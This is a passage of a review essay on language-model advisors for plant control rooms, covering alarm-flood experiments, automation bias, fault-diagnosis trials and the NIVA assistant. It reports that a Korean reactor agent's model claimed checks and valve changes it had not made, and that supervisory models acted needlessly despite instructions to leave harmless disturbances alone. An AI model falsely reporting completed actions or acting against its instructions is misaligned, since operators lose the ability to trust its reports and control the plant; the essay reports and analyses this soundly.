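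The way the team measured awareness makes the result hard to interpret. During each fault, a researcher asked questions at around the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes. Participants without the aid had to say which of two alarms needed attention first, and why an alarm had gone off. For participants with the aid, Amazu and colleagues list different questions, such as what the aid's suggestion was about and whether it was clear. A person could answer those from the suggestion alone, without knowing what the reactor was doing. Researchers testing a language model advisor should ask all participants the same questions about the plant.

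In a second measure, participants rated their own awareness after each fault. Low ratings were associated with failure, but participants who had just overheated a reactor probably knew it had gone badly and rated themselves lower for that reason.

Participants also rated how much each tool had helped. During the alarm flood, group 2 rated the coloured alarm list 4.14 out of 5, while people with the white list rated it 2.19 for showing priorities. Ratings for the procedures fell in every group during the flood and were lowest in group 4, at 3.10, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. It makes sense that written steps are less helpful when alarms keep interrupting the reader, and an advisor's paragraphs would have the same problem.

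Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier nuclear experiment with more favourable results, in which Hsieh and colleagues (2012) trained 32 graduate students to identify which abnormal operating procedure fitted a plant's condition. A support system cut both errors and decision time by 25% and lowered mental workload. Such aids probably work best on narrow tasks like this one, where the set of possible answers is known.

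### Automation in nuclear simulators

More assistance does not always reduce an operator's workload. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report two experiments for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*. Participants played reactor operators in a crew of three and worked through emergency procedures on a simulator.

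The researchers compared two ways of dividing work between operators and software. Under management by consent, the software proposes a step and waits for the operator's approval. Under management by exception, it goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Management by exception removes a click from every step, so one might expect it to feel easier.

Under management by exception, people reported more workload and time pressure in some conditions, especially in the simpler tasks. They responded faster in some tasks but not in others. The time pressure probably arose because the operator had to finish checking each step before the software carried it out. An advisor that only recommends lets the operator set the pace, which may matter more than saving a click to approve each step.

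People who expected automation to be perfect had higher workload and more variable performance. Average trust in the software barely differed between the two arrangements. Brain and heart measurements detected some effects that the questionnaires missed, so survey responses showing that operators were happy with an advisor would not be enough to establish how hard they were working.

*Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) compared the difficulty of three kinds of control room task. University students were trained to use simplified reactor controls, then asked to confirm readings, operate controls and watch for changes. Watching for changes was the most difficult and produced the most workload in every session. This supports giving the monitoring to software, but it also suggests that watching the software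 for rare mistakes would itself be tiring.

According to Amazu and colleagues, earlier research by Braarud at a nuclear control room simulator found that the number of alarms and the amount of interaction with the screens were important for distinguishing high workload from low.

The NRC researchers defend the use of students for tasks that depend on rules and practised skills. They avoided tasks that require deep knowledge of the plant, because students lack it. Detecting a wrong diagnosis requires that knowledge. Student experiments can therefore show a good deal about whether a screen is easy to use, but much less about whether a board operator would notice that an advisor has identified the wrong pump as the cause. Experienced operators might catch more errors than students, or they might check less because they are busier.

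### False alarms and automation bias

The experiments did not include deliberately wrong advice in any of the three formaldehyde faults. They measured the benefit of a working aid but did not test what people do when it fails.

The classic evidence on how people use automated decision aids comes from aviation. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Students who had it missed events that it failed to report, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. On the monitoring task, they did worse overall than students without the computer. Mosier and colleagues had found similar errors among airline pilots the year before, so experience does not eliminate them.

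In other experiments, people have the opposite problem and ignore an aid that performs better than they do. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) review research on the "cry wolf" effect, the alarm fatigue that follows many false alarms, and report an experiment with 80 students in Tel Aviv.

Each student played a factory inspector and sorted products by the length of bars on a screen. The researchers set the difficulty so that an unaided person would be right about 80% of the time. Half the students then got an aid whose red and green signals were right 90% of the time, and the other half got one that was right 70%. The sensible course was roughly to trust the 90% aid and ignore the 70% one.

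The students relied too little on the good aid and too much on the poor one. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their reliance on the good aid but did not stop them from using the poor one. Students who trusted the aid more followed it more, but their confidence in their own judgement made no difference. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate and try to share decisions with it, even when the person or the aid should decide alone.

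This casts doubt on the idea that operators will learn when to trust an advisor. The students had 80 practice decisions with immediate, certain feedback, whereas a board operator may not learn until weeks later that the pump was fine, or may never find out.

The aid's warnings were also more likely to be right in the laboratory than they would be in a plant, because half the laboratory products were faulty. Suppose an aid flags 90% of faults and 10% of healthy cases, but only one case in 100 is a fault. In 1,000 cases, it will flag nine of the ten faults and 99 healthy cases. Only nine of its 108 warnings, or about 8%, will be right, so operators who trusted the aid in the laboratory would soon learn to ignore it in a plant.

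Removing needless alarms is the obvious remedy for the cry wolf effect. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) reports a hospital experiment in which 30 nurses and nursing assistants looked after mannequins while a patient monitor sounded alarms. There were 18 alarms with the default settings and 11 with settings adjusted to the patient. With the adjusted settings, the share of alarms that people dealt with rose from 68.9% to 86.7%, and the share they handled wrongly fell from 9.5% to 2.6%. Workload fell from 57.6 to 52.4 on the NASA index.

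The percentage of alarms that people dealt with could have risen simply because the alarms they sensibly ignored were gone. All seven removed alarms required no action, and eight alarms in each set required action. On average, people dealt with about 12 of the 18 alarms and between nine and ten of the 11. The fall in errors and workload is better evidence that a shorter list helped.

All these experiments were short. A session of an hour or two can't reproduce the weeks of ordinary shifts that lead to alarm fatigue, or show how people behave towards an advisor that has been right for six months.

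### Trials with language models

*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) reports the language model trial closest to control-room work. Participants did two tasks about a factory's performance with a chatbot and two with an ordinary dashboard, and filled in the NASA workload questionnaire after each task. The researchers varied the order and reset the chatbot between tasks so that it could not use earlier answers. This is a good way to compare the two interfaces, but looking up or interpreting factory figures is quite different from controlling a plant while alarms sound.

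Some projects claim a benefit for operators without measuring it. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) connects a language model to a laboratory rig with heaters, pumps and coolant loops, and states that the model's plain-language descriptions reduce cognitive load. Its case study tests whether the model interprets the readings correctly. Even correct descriptions can add to operators' load, because operators have to read them as well as the gauges.

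*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a better test, planned for the control room of a particle detector at CERN. Operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the researchers would compare the advice with the commands operators gave. They also plan to measure workload, trust and the delay before each answer. Marking would give operators a small extra task with every message. It would also provide some of the feedback that helped Wiczorek and Meyer's students, but only if the operator knows whether the suggestion was right.

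Lindberg and Christiansson's 2026 thesis, *Evaluating LLM Adaptation Strategies in Physical Security Operations*, compares several ways of adapting a language model to security control rooms, where alarm fatigue is also a problem. Security staff dispatch guards rather than control an industrial process, so good results there would still need repeating in a plant.

Cho and Lee (2026) point out in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* that most research on AI diagnosis aims for accuracy and pays little attention to how to present the result to operators. Their design puts the leading diagnosis at the top. Operators can also open a list of other candidates with confidence levels, the readings behind each one, the time left before the reactor trips and a check for faulty sensors. This should make a wrong diagnosis easier to catch, but the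 paper covers only the design and doesn't test whether operators would open those extra panels in an emergency.

A convincing trial would put working board operators on a simulator of their own plant and give them an alarm flood. One group would use the advisor and another would get only a better alarm list, since the formaldehyde results suggest that such a list may be hard to outperform. The advisor would have to give some wrong advice. If each operator instead tried both, on different faults, the trial would need fewer operators, but probably still more than one refinery employs.

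### A time budget for advice

A simple calculation shows what an advisor has to achieve to relieve overload:

Net time saved = alarms removed × handling time − messages × (reading time + checking time)

Suppose an advisor sends eight messages in 10 minutes. Each is about 65 words long and takes 20 seconds to read and 40 seconds to check against the screens. Reading and checking all eight takes 8 × 60 = 480 seconds, or eight minutes, which leaves the operator two minutes to run the plant.

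Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the operator would have spent on each alarm.

| Time the operator spends on an alarm | Alarms the eight messages must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds (a glance and a click) | 240 |
| 10 seconds | 48 |
| 30 seconds | 16 |
| 60 seconds | 8 |

Eight messages could save at least as much time as they take in a moderate alarm flood, where every alarm takes real work. In an extreme flood, operators only glance at most alarms or don't look at them at all, and removing an alarm that nobody would have read saves no time. At Toledo, about 102 alarms arrived every 10 minutes on the evening of the fire. If each took two seconds, removing them all would have saved the two operators less than three and a half minutes between them, while reading and checking eight messages would have taken eight minutes.

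A single message does much better. If it took a minute to check and replaced the roughly 75 repeat alarms in each 10 minutes, it would have saved 150 seconds, for a net saving of 90 seconds. But ordinary filtering could have removed many of those repeats without adding a message to check.

These reading and checking times are assumptions, because the published results of the experiments above give reaction and recovery times but not how long people spent checking advice. The closest measured figure is Hsieh and colleagues' 25% cut in decision time, which presumably includes the time spent using the aid. At that rate, a 60-second decision would take 45 seconds. The formaldehyde results also roughly fit the formula. In the two simple faults, the aid led to fewer alarms, which saved time to offset the reading. In the flood, it made no clear difference to the number of alarms, so any time saved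 had to come from a quicker diagnosis.

Reading the eight messages takes an overloaded operator 160 seconds, or 480 if the operator also checks them all. Automation bias may therefore come less from laziness than from a lack of time. A plant that expects operators to check every message has to give them time to do it, or else decide which messages matter most. Checking only the two with the worst possible consequences would reduce the total to 240 seconds.

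Shorter messages are a safer way to help. At 200 words a minute, an operator reads a 20-word message in six seconds. If the message also shows the one instrument reading that would prove it wrong, checking that reading might take another five seconds. The operator would then need about a minute and a half to read and check eight messages. This works only when the instrument reading is on the screen and the operator can trust it.

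The average also doesn't show whether messages arrive in bunches. If four of the eight one-minute messages arrive in the first two minutes, the operator can't finish the fourth until at least the fourth minute, so at least one message will wait two minutes for a full check. The operators at Toledo had less than two minutes as the overhead drum filled. An advisor would have to put its most urgent message first and withdraw any that were out of date.

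Wrong advice does harm beyond the time it takes to read. If one of the eight messages sends the operator after the wrong fault for five minutes, it adds 300 seconds to the operator's workload while the real fault gets worse. But a message that prevents a fire is worth having even if it takes up ten minutes of the operator's time. The budget measures overload, so a plant would need to judge the advisor's effect on safety separately.

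Researchers could fairly easily replace the assumed times with measured ones. Eye tracking measures how long someone looks at a message, and the simulator log records which screens they open afterwards. Amazu and colleagues collected both kinds of data, so they may already be able to estimate how long their participants spent reading the aid's advice and how many checked the plant screens before following it.

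## Tests of language models that diagnose plant faults

The simulator experiments measured how an aid affects the people using it, but not how often a language model diagnoses plant faults correctly. Other researchers have tested this separately, mostly on simulated plants with no operator present. The design with the least room for error uses physics-based software to make the diagnosis and a language model only to explain it. In the most thorough test of language models that diagnose faults themselves, the main model's first answer was right in about a quarter of runs and its last answer in two-thirds. Even a far more accurate advisor could give mostly false warnings, because real faults are rare.

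### PRO-AID: software finds the fault and the model explains it

PRO-AID is fault-finding software from Argonne, a US government laboratory. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) connected it to GPT-4, an OpenAI model far weaker than current ones.

PRO-AID holds a set of equations for how healthy equipment behaves. In a heat exchanger, for example, the heat that the hot stream loses should match the heat that the cold stream gains. The software puts the sensor readings into the equation and subtracts one side from the other:

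Residual = heat lost by the hot stream − heat gained by the cold stream

If the residual is close to zero, the readings agree with the physics. If it isn't, at least one sensor or piece of equipment in that equation is faulty. Each fault affects its own set of equations, so the pattern of residuals indicates the cause. Where the plant has no sensor, PRO-AID calculates the missing value from other readings. The accuracy of this "virtual sensor" depends on the accuracy of those readings.

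A second program, the symbolic engine, keeps a map of which sensors, equipment and faults belong to which equations. It selects the relevant part of the map, the recent readings and PRO-AID's diagnosis as input for GPT-4. GPT-4 can then answer questions from this material instead of from memory, which makes invented answers less likely. But the engine controls only the input, and Dave and colleagues don't describe any program that compares GPT-4's answers with the diagnosis before the operator reads them. Such a check would be easy to add, at least for the name of the fault.

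### One fault from start to finish

The test took place at an Argonne facility that circulates liquid sodium, a coolant for some reactor designs. A heat exchanger in the facility's purification loop has a temperature sensor, TC 117, where the hot stream leaves. Operators added 10 °C to this sensor's output. The sodium was no hotter, so the correct diagnosis was a sensor fault.

1. About 500 seconds into the test, TC 117 starts to read 10 °C too high.
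2. Several equations stop balancing. PRO-AID waits about a minute, until the differences are too large to be measurement noise.
3. Residuals 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 are no longer zero, but residual 4 still is.
4. Only one fault fits this pattern, a bad TC 117.
5. GPT-4 names the sensor and lists the five equations that failed, with the readings that each one uses.

Residual 4 is probably the best evidence that TC 117 is faulty. The five failed equations all use TC 117's reading. Three of them each replace another temperature sensor's reading with a calculated value, and residual 4 presumably does the same for TC 117, so it balances without the bad reading. An operator could confirm the diagnosis in seconds by comparing TC 117's reading with its calculated value, but GPT-4's explanation listed only the failed equations.

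The researchers then asked GPT-4 why the other faults had been ruled out. It correctly answered that each would have produced a different pattern, and it listed faults 1 to 4 and 7 to 9. Fault 6 was the diagnosis, but the answer did not mention fault 5. There may be no fault 5 in the system, but an operator reading the answer could not tell whether PRO-AID had ruled it out or GPT-4 had skipped it.

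GPT-4's reasoning was weaker when it interpreted statistics from a single sensor, where no equation determined the answer. It described the healthy sensor TC 119 as "becoming less consistent over time", which would also fit a failing sensor, and then correctly concluded that the sensor was working normally.

A test on one fault can't establish an accuracy rate. Argonne National Laboratory now describes a fuller version of PRO-AID that ranks possible faults by probability and drops a failed sensor from its calculations. The laboratory has used PRO-AID with data from two US nuclear utilities and in studies with plant operators on a full simulator. It says PRO-AID's use of physics keeps false alarms to a minimum but doesn't give a false alarm rate.

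The newer version also uses AI to convert an image of the plant's piping drawing into input for the equations. If the AI gets a connection wrong, every later diagnosis could be based on that mistake, and the language model's explanations would be just as clear. However, an engineer can check the conversion against the drawing once, when there are no alarms to handle.

### Agents that plan a recovery

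In other designs, the language model plans the response to a fault. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), Vyas, Gill and colleagues built a system of agents, programs that each handle one step and pass on the result. Monitoring software identifies the fault. A language model chooses the state that the plant should move to, and a second call to the model chooses which pumps, valves or setpoints to adjust to get it there. A simulation tests the plan, and fixed rules approve it or send it back with a reason. If the model runs out of attempts, a fixed safety response takes over.

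The tests used two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 on two simulated plants. One plant mixes liquids in four tanks, and the other is a single stirred reactor with a cooling jacket. Each model had ten attempts at each fault.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini, successes out of 10 | GPT-4o-mini, successes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing: failed pump | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: weak pump | 10 | 5 |
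| Mixing: clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weak pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

The newer model succeeded in 78 of 80 runs and the older one in 64. Some successes had drawbacks. With the fouled cooling surface, for example, the model kept the reactor safe by cutting the feed, which also cut production. The average run took between 33 and 52 seconds. A single answer from a model took only two or three seconds, and most of the remaining time went to simulation, data retrieval and repeated steps.

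These are good results for such small models, but they don't measure diagnosis, because the monitoring software identified the fault for the models. Vyas and colleagues left fault-finding out of the test because it usually requires more evidence and stronger reasoning, but operators often need help with it during an upset.

### A model as supervisor of a chemical plant

In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) tested fault diagnosis on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used since 1993. Its reactor, separator and other vessels feed material back to one another, so a change in one place can cause trouble elsewhere hours later.

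Ordinary controllers ran the plant, and a language model supervised them. The model received a summary of the plant's condition whenever a new alarm sounded and at regular intervals. Each time, it had to pick one of 12 diagnoses and one action. It could change a setpoint, switch on a prepared control function, start an approved procedure, shut the plant down or do nothing, but could not move a valve directly.

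The test used 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 runs of 48 simulated hours each. In 15 of those runs, the plant would have stayed within its limits without any help, so the right choice was to do nothing.

| Supervisor | Right diagnosis at the end, of 39 | Right diagnosis reached and kept, of 39 | Plant trips, of 39 | Needless action, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
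| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 26 | 22 | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 27 | 24 | 1 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25 | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Sonnet-5 at high effort, the main model in the study, gave a correct first diagnosis in only 10 of 39 runs. Timing may explain some of the errors, because most disturbances began two hours into the run, when a routine check was also due, and the readings may barely have changed by then. An operator would still have read that first diagnosis. In seven runs, the model named the right cause at some point but ended with a wrong one.

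The models were still much better than the fixed rules at naming causes, which is encouraging for their use as advisors. They were less useful as supervisors. Conventional control with all its functions switched on had no trips, took no needless actions, and made an average of 1,123 cubic metres of product per run, compared with 987 to 1,058 for the models.

In one scenario, the summary at first showed the target and measured product grades but not the gap between them. When the target changed, Sonnet-5 did nothing, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off. Alhazmi then had ordinary software calculate the gap and add it to the summary. With this change, the same model acted in all three runs, and the error fell to 0.2 points. Before buying a stronger model, a plant could check whether its advisor receives such differences, including the flow into each unit minus the flow out.

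### The Korean reactor agent

Lee, Kim and Yu (2025) of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, in *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor*, used a training simulator of a small reactor and a separate neural network to make the diagnosis. The network reads 62 values and picks one of 11 conditions. It was right 98.42% of the time when nothing was wrong, and nearly always right about the malfunctions. The language model passes on requests, operates the simulator and reports back in ordinary sentences.

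In a demonstration, the system recognised a break in a steam line and started to cool the reactor, but the cooldown failed because of the simulator's limits. When following a written procedure, the system asked for approval before each step. But the language model sometimes reported checks and changes that it had not made, and made them only when the user told it to again. An operator who approves a step and then reads that it is complete has no reason to look further. The plant's record of valve positions and setpoints would have shown that these reports were false, so the console should base its "done" message on that record.

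Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, extended the system to handle an abnormal boron concentration and to write a new procedure using an existing one as a template. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control*, then ran GPT-4o 100 times through a reactor trip and restart, with 26 steps and 66 separate actions. They repeated this with three copies of the model, one to plan, one to approve the plan and one to carry it out once approved. The completion rate rose from 66.12% to 78.46%. These rates probably include partial completion, because scoring each of the 100 trials as a success or a failure would have given whole numbers. Both versions took a little under four minutes.

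### What the checks caught and missed

In the Korean test, the approving copy stopped some bad plans before they reached the simulator. Some runs also stalled because the planner could not write a plan that the approving copy would accept. A stall is safer than a wrong action, but it would leave an operator without advice during an upset.

The simulation and fixed rules used by Vyas and colleagues had a similar record. With the stuck cooling valve, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded every time, typically after about two corrections. GPT-4o-mini failed six times out of ten, and corrections never turned a failing run into a success. The check could give the reason for rejecting a plan, but the model had to produce a better one. With the weak pump, GPT-4o-mini kept switching on the main pump in addition to the equipment in the plan. With the faulty sensor, it planned an unnecessary detour around working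 equipment and then carried out that wrong plan without error.

Before each action, Alhazmi's checks simulated the next six hours with and without it, so they could not detect effects that appeared later. All three trips in the models' 156 runs came from a series of actions that looked acceptable one at a time. In one, GLM-5.2 made five changes over about six hours in response to a variation in the feed that would have been harmless if left alone. Together, the changes made the liquid levels swing, and a vessel drained to its trip point seven hours after the last change.

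The paper is inconsistent about whether the checks rejected anything in the three runs that tripped. One passage says they rejected nothing, but another places the study's only two simulation vetoes in one of those runs. Either way, the checks had little effect. When Alhazmi switched them off for Sonnet-5 at high effort, the model still completed all 39 runs without a trip.

Instructions did not stop needless action either. The models acted in 40 of 60 harmless runs, even though their prompt included an instruction to leave self-correcting disturbances alone and they had an accurate six-hour forecast of what would happen if they did. Alhazmi recommends a hard rule that blocks action whenever the forecast stays within limits. In a small pilot with a cautious version of that rule, the model worked without an operator about 41% of the time, down from 100%. That reduction may be worth accepting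 for an advisor, since the operator is there anyway.

Checking an action also doesn't confirm the diagnosis behind it. In a side experiment, Alhazmi trained a simple statistical classifier that identified the right fault only 52% of the time in new scenarios. Acting on its diagnoses still avoided every trip, because one general response worked for most faults. An operator who follows an advisor and sees the plant recover may conclude that the diagnosis was right and send a maintenance crew to the wrong pump.

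### Bad sensors, combined faults and unfamiliar ones

The tests included few faulty sensors. PRO-AID found one, and the mixing plant's monitoring software reported another to the models. Alhazmi's scenarios had none, and his forecasts used the simulator's exact internal state, including future disturbances, information that isn't available in a real plant. He chose this setup so that any remaining mistakes would come from the models or the checks rather than from poor measurements, but his results are probably better than a real plant would get.

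Even a physics-based method can fail to identify combined faults. Suppose that TC 117 and a second sensor, TC 119, fail at the same time at the sodium facility. Every equation in the example probably uses at least one of them, so all the residuals would move. A single bad flow meter could produce the same pattern, because its reading appears in all five equations that GPT-4 listed. A ranked list of causes would help if the operator read past the first line. In Alhazmi's study, two of the three trips happened in the four scenarios that combined two changes, which suggests that combined faults may be harder to handle, although three trips are too few to prove anything.

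Unforeseen faults pose a different problem for each design. The Korean network has to choose one of its 11 conditions, so it will mislabel a new fault as one of them. The simulation used by Vyas and colleagues can test recovery only from faults that someone has already modelled. PRO-AID should do better, because an equation that no longer holds shows that something is wrong even if the cause has no name. It could then usefully list the readings that disagree, without giving a diagnosis.

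A language model's general knowledge might fill the gap, but that knowledge can be less reliable than a high test score suggests. Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, trained a small open model on questions such as which sensor would best reveal a winding fault in an electric motor. It got 88% of the test questions right. When the researchers reordered and relabelled the options, reworded the questions and added tempting wrong answers, its score fell to between 41% and 43%, even though the machines and faults were the same. Larger models should do better, but a plant could test any advisor similarly by asking about the same fault in several ways.

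None of these studies replayed a recorded alarm flood from a real plant. Alhazmi's summary has a fixed maximum length and keeps active alarms at the top when space runs short, which is sensible preparation for a flood. But the system waits at least 15 minutes between decisions. At Toledo, only 16 minutes passed between the absorber tower's alarms and the overflow, so such an advisor could have made only one or two decisions. Alhazmi also fixed the delay before each action at three minutes, so the study includes no measured answer times.

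### Do models trust their tools too much?

Most of these designs have a language model read the output of other software, so it matters whether the model notices when that software is wrong. The best evidence comes from computer security. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked 11 model set-ups to find flaws in short pieces of code accompanied by notes from an analysis program. Some of the notes were false. A false assurance described a safety check that the code did not contain, and a false alarm reported a check as missing when it was there.

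False assurances did more harm than false alarms. The models accepted the assurances without examining them, and their detection rate for real flaws was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same lines. False alarms never clearly lowered accuracy, because the models searched for the check that was said to be missing and found it.

FirstEnergy's operators made much the same mistake in 2003, when they took the lack of alarms as proof that the grid was fine. A plant advisor might do worse than the models that reviewed code in the experiment. Those models could have caught every false note by checking it against the code, but an advisor that reads "flow meter healthy" may have nothing to check it against.

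At Texas A&M University's thermal test rig, GPT-4o reads both live sensors and a digital twin, a simulation that predicts how the rig will respond. According to *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, the twin once predicted 1,096 watts of electric power when the true figure was 1,889, an error of 42%. The rig has no generator, so the researchers count 45% of the heat reaching the last loop as electricity. By the twin's numbers, 5,332 watts of heat went in and only about 2,400 reached that loop, which is implausible for a well-insulated rig in a steady state. A heat balance like PRO-AID's would have caught the error before a language model based advice on it.

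Warnings in the prompt are a poor remedy. Liu and Gao tried several, and the most promising one failed when they repeated the test on new code. Checking each note in a separate step worked better, recovering 12 percentage points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance. In a control room, this check should use a different instrument where one is available and should include statements that everything is normal.

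### Adjusting advice to the operator

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built around a Chinese reactor simulator, that tries to account for the operator as well as the plant. The system identifies the event and finds the right procedure and screen buttons. It then runs a computer model of human attention and memory to estimate how long the operator will need and how overloaded they are. When the estimated risk of human error is low, the system may help the operator move between screens. When the risk is high, it may only make suggestions, with an explanation, and the operator has to approve them.

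This is a reasonable idea for an alarm flood, but it may add to the operator's overload by giving them more text to read and another approval to give. The module that estimates the risk can also take up to 150 seconds. At Toledo's average rate that evening, about 25 more alarms would have arrived in that time. The researchers report recruiting three graduate students but later refer to six participants. They also report that the predicted times and workload matched their measurements, but they did not measure whether the guidance was correct or whether it helped.

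*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* describes a simpler assistant planned for CERN's ALICE detector. The first version can only read data. Each passage it retrieves has a version and a date, and experts retire old procedures from its library. A separate classifier rates how serious a problem is, and the language model cannot change that rating. Later versions may offer a few approved commands, with a preview of exactly what each would do. The team wants 95% of answers to arrive within a few seconds but has no results yet.

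### What a 1% false-warning rate means in a control room

In this example with invented figures, an advisor checks one part of a plant every ten minutes, or 144 times a day. It gives a false warning in 1% of its checks on healthy equipment. One real fault occurs in 30 days and, to keep the calculation simple, is present at only one check. The advisor has a 95% chance of detecting it.

In 30 days the advisor makes 4,320 checks, and the equipment is healthy in 4,319 of them. On average, it gives about 43 false warnings (1% of 4,319) and 0.95 true ones.

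Share of warnings that are true = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 43.19) = about 2%

This advisor would give the operator about three false warnings every two days and one true warning a month, even though the developer could fairly describe it as 99% accurate. These warnings would add little to a normal alarm load, so the main harm would be alarm fatigue. If the advisor watched 20 such parts of the plant, there would also be about 29 warnings a day to deal with.

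A rate of 1% is not especially pessimistic. The Korean network, though accurate, was wrong about a healthy reactor 1.58% of the time. Alhazmi's models did worse, but they were tested on disturbed plants rather than quiet ones. The models acted needlessly in two-thirds of the harmless runs, or roughly 9% of the time per decision if each run had 12 independent decisions.

For half the warnings to be true, the false-warning rate would have to fall to about 0.022%, or one in 4,500 checks. Engineers could be reasonably confident of that rate only after the advisor had run on healthy equipment for about three months without a false warning.

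Waiting for two warnings in a row is an easier improvement. If errors were independent, this would cut false warnings to about one every two months, and about two-thirds of all warnings would be true. But real errors tend to repeat. For example, a stuck gauge that causes a false warning at 2:00 will still be stuck at 2:10. Waiting also delays true warnings by ten minutes and misses any fault that ends before the second check.

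Asking the advisor only after an alarm changes the result much more. Suppose 20 alarms sound in that part of the plant in 30 days, and one of them comes from the real fault.

| When the advisor checks | Healthy checks in 30 days | False-warning rate | False warnings | True warnings | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every ten minutes | 4,319 | 1% | 43 | 0.95 | 2% |
| Only after an alarm | 19 | 1% | 0.19 | 0.95 | 83% |
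| Only after an alarm, with harder cases | 19 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.95 | 33% |

The second row differs from the first because the alarm has removed most of the cases the model could get wrong, not because the model is better. The third row is probably more realistic, because the readings are already unusual when an alarm sounds and a healthy plant is harder to recognise. Even so, one warning in three would be true, and a wrong answer would do less harm, since the operator has already stopped to look at the equipment.

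The advisor can't find a fault that sets off no alarm. If the alarms catch four faults out of five, the share of faults that the advisor detects falls from 95% to 76%. It also helps only with diagnosing problems, not with noticing them.

An alarm flood removes much of the advantage. If 102 alarms arrived in ten minutes and the advisor ran a new check for each, it would give about one false warning at the 1% rate and about ten at the 10% rate. At a minute each, checking those ten would take the operator the whole ten minutes. To avoid this, the advisor would have to treat the flood as one event and check it once, which again requires deciding which alarms belong together.

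## The assistant offered to US nuclear plants and the official limits on such tools

Most of the diagnostic systems above have run only on simulators and laboratory rigs. US nuclear plants can already use NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, a language model tool with the simpler job of searching documents and answering questions about them. There is no sign that anyone uses it at a live reactor console. Its developers are working on a feature that suggests why equipment is failing. US and allied agencies have advised against letting language models make safety decisions, but they have not said whether advice to an operator counts as one.

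### What NIVA searches

Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up, launched the assistant, NIVA, on 18 August 2026 with three industry bodies. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sets standards for plants and evaluates them, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) does research for power companies, and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) is a trade association. The three bodies chose Atomic Canyon through a competition, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*.

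World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes NIVA's two parts. The Knowledge Assistant answers questions from the NRC's guides, INPO's standards and documents from EPRI and NEI. The Operating Experience Assistant searches records of events at nuclear plants.

Both rely on FERMI, a family of models that Atomic Canyon trained on more than 53 million pages from the NRC. Such models turn each passage into a list of numbers, so passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software does the same with the question and finds the closest passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. An engineer who asks about a pump that "shakes on start-up" could therefore find a report that mentions only "high vibration during acceleration", which a keyword search would miss.

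Nuclear Engineering International reports that each answer includes in-text citations, so the reader can open the original record. The reader can then quickly check that a document exists and supports the answer, but still has to check whether the document applies to their plant's equipment and whether a newer edition has replaced it. Citations also don't help the reader find relevant reports that the search missed.

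### Who uses it, and where

Plants tried the two assistants for six months before the launch. The early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors at 12 plants. By October 2026, nearly all 94 US reactors had received an offer to bring AI into their operations and most had accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). That count seems to cover AI tools in general, since the article also discusses Nuclearn, a competitor that claims more than 65 US partners. It therefore isn't clear how many plants use NIVA or how often.

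"Operations" here appears to mean the business of running a plant, most of which is paperwork. According to the same article, the models from both companies "don't go anywhere near power plant operations", which must mean the reactor itself. This is consistent with NIVA's listed sources, none of which is a live measurement. Someone in a control room could presumably open NIVA on an office computer to look up a past event, but they would have to type in what the plant was doing.

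Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, does not expect AI to make decisions about running plants in the short or long term, according to a Chinese summary of the IEEE Spectrum article, 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026). This does not rule out AI advising the people who make those decisions.

### What the pilot measured

The launch announcements give the length of the pilot and name one large user, but don't give an error rate, the number of questions asked or the time saved. Austin (2026) presented EPRI's slides, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, to the NRC in March, while the pilot was under way. According to the slides, the pilot will determine the cost of a full version. They set no accuracy target and label every screenshot "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT", a warning that would be worth keeping in the finished product.

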